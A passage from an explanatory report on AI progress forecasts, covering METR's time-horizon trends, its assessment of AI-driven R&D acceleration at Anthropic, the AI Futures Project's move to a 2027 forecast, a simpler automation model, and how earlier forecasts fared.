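The doubling time may also change. Starting from 3.6 months, the 16 doublings would take about two and a half years if each took 10% less time than the one before, and almost eleven years if each took 10% longer. The same changes would move the date of the first month-long task at 50% success by less than two weeks. Forecasters who disagree about whether progress will speed up can therefore agree about 2027 and still differ by many years on when robust agency will arrive.

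The method assumes every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this is not true of short tasks. Going from week-long to year-long tasks could be easier or harder than going from hour-long to week-long tasks.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Horizons could grow faster if AI helps build better AI. The most detailed outside study of this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

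METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based the published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

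METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the headline figure suggests. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals'. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Most of the evidence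 for a lasting acceleration comes from models that outsiders can't test.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR may therefore have had a stronger case than it could publish. But it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the matter either.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

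Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the finding to mean that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured. Progress on an index of well-specified tasks can become twice as fast while agents still make the same rare mistakes or remain poor at deciding what to work on.

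The recent doubling time of 3.6 months already includes much of any acceleration so far, so halving it because Anthropic's progress has doubled would count the same speed-up twice. Only further acceleration would bring the dates in the table forward.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

Lifland and colleagues based their new forecast mainly on METR's assessment. They calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a doubling in speed to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). If the total speedup was 1.4, METR's lower figure, the same calculation gives only about 1.3.

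The result surprised them because, in August, even their fastest forecast had put the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, who made that forecast, had at the time put the odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%.

Their model, the AI Futures Model, simulates a feedback loop. More computing power and better algorithms produce better AI, which automates more programming and later more research, which improves the algorithms again. The original version used METR's time horizons to set how good AI must be to replace human programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, identify two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows how long the time horizon would need to be, and people disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially. According to METR, changing the assumption about growth could move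 the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

By August the group preferred to base its forecast on how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long this gain takes to double. They then extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. This method avoids choosing a task length, but it depends on measuring the speed-up correctly, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged theirs.

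For the November update, Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the speed-ups that AI developers' staff report gave mid-2028.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027.
- Keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold acceleration in November gave a median of February 2027.

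Several of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. An error in Anthropic's data, or something unusual about the company, would affect all of those methods at once.

The February date is also doubtful because it comes from a small minority of simulated futures in a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. If the model was wrong about how automation works, and not just in its settings, the futures used for the new date may be no better a guide than the others. The dates were later when the simulated futures also had to show an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May. Lifland and colleagues explored why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

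In the median surviving future, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. The public evidence doesn't show agents at that level, though unreleased models may be better. METR's staff found no clearly useful design among the evaluations that models wrote for its November tests, and OpenAI's researchers still criticised their agents' judgement.

### A simpler model with a later date

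Kwa built METR's simpler model because the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable numbers, while this one has eight. Its main equation gives the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

S is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI quickly does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling the staff. If it does 99% of them, the effect is the same as having a hundred times the staff. The exponent α sets how much extra labour helps, ζ does the same for computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

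Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and rises with C × S along an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%. With the middle of Kwa's assumed ranges and C × S growing 13-fold a year, f takes a little over two and a half years to go from 90% to 99%, and about as long again to reach 99.9%. The simulations also account for automation speeding up research and for computing power growing more slowly from 2029. Their median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

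Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. He is more confident that reasonable models will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

The model predates METR's assessment of Anthropic and is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's reading of that assessment. With Kwa's middle values, α is about 0.2, so extra labour speeds up research only slightly. Speeding up software progress 1.7 times through labour alone would take about twelve times as much labour, so AI would have to do around 92% of the work. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, though the index uses a demanding definition of "leading".

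One explanation is that METR's guess of 80% is too high, which would weaken the case for 2027. Other explanations are that labour matters more than Kwa assumed or that AI also helps by getting more out of each experiment. Either of these would make Kwa's forecast of 2032 too late.

### Reasons for slower forecasts

Karpathy and Patel both think agents lack abilities that more of the current training won't quickly provide, especially the ability to learn from experience. They made their forecasts in 2025, before the largest successes with agents, such as the rewrite of Bun.

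Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured reliability, argued in a 2025 essay that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations have to redesign work, set rules and learn where the technology is safe. Their forecast is about how quickly AI is adopted, so a dependable agent in 2028 would not refute it, and slow adoption would not show that dependable agents were still far off.

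Naam relies on more recent evidence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known work, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times the one in OpenAI's records and 114 times the one in Google's. The OpenAI comparison is between about 22 hours in the scenario and 12 minutes in practice. As the usage records showed, ratios at 80% success exaggerate the difference between agents, but a scenario about unsupervised research does require high success rates.

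Limits on computing power for training may also slow progress. Developers made much of the fast progress since 2024 by using far more computing power for reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, they can't keep giving it ten times more without much larger data centres. Some forecasters therefore expected progress to return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November results show no slowdown so far.

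#### Work that is hard to grade

The fast forecasts will be right only if progress on benchmarks carries over to work that a program can't grade. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a program can grade the work. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train for.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI has since tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

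The models were current and the judges knew the work well, but leading on benchmarks still did not make a model good enough to replace a colleague. One research group's standard is not typical of all jobs, and a model could be very useful without meeting it. If the next few generations improve on similar tests about as fast as their index scores rise, the case for robust agency arriving in 2027 or 2028 will become much stronger.

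#### The wait for each extra nine

Karpathy bases his other argument on his experience leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars. A car could drive well in a demonstration years before it could drive safely without supervision. He called the remaining work a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%.

In the half-life model, each extra nine of reliability also requires the failure rate to fall about tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon. Those doublings would take a year at METR's latest pace and 17 months at the pace in OpenAI's records. Rabanser and colleagues thought that unsupervised, high-stakes work needs between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. On these assumptions, agents would reach that range between one and about four years after they reached 99% on tasks of the same length.

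METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. If so, reliability will lag by a fixed number of doublings, which take less time when progress is faster. OpenAI's records suggest that the lag is growing instead. The 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon in March and about an eighth in October, so the lag grew from about two doublings to three.

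That comparison depends heavily on a very uncertain 80% horizon, and impossible requests could explain part of it. If one request in twenty is impossible, no agent can complete 99% of requests, so there is no date to forecast for that standard. A more useful standard would require the agent to complete the possible requests and recognise the impossible ones.

Rabanser and colleagues give a more hopeful estimate of about three years to full reliability, based on a straight-line projection, but they doubt it for the same reason as Karpathy.

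### How earlier forecasts have fared

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His forecast was partly right for software, but early. Many programmers used agents in 2025, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, output nearly doubled only in the spring of 2026. Agents achieved much less in other fields, judging by the first Remote Labor Index scores and by how briefly most agents ran in Pan and colleagues' survey. The experts who had predicted a large speed-up in METR's first trial were also wrong.

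The numerical milestones in *AI 2027* were also too early. A commenter under tdko's posts pointed out that the scenario required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. By then, the best score had risen only from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, about half the expected gain. Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest-growing curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August, and METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was about 27 minutes.

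In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the expected pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. At 65% of the expected pace, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues have explained that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were later.

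In 2026, several forecasters underestimated progress instead. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November, METR reportedly measured a horizon of one working week, which is at the top of her January range.

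A forecast of slow progress on freelance work also failed. Udari Madhushani Sehwag said a rapid jump was unlikely, but within weeks the best score on the Remote Labor Index almost quadrupled. Changes to the test set-up contributed, so a forecast based on models alone can miss gains from a better scaffold or a larger budget.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), he said that a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 had seemed plausible, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, below METR's main estimate.

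OpenAI says it met the first of its two research goals on schedule. Altman had promised a research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028, and the company announced the intern in September 2026. The intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction, so it provides little evidence about when an agent will be able to choose what to research.

Forecasters mostly overestimated progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. Some may have overcorrected for the previous year's mistake. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029. By November, Kokotajlo expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.
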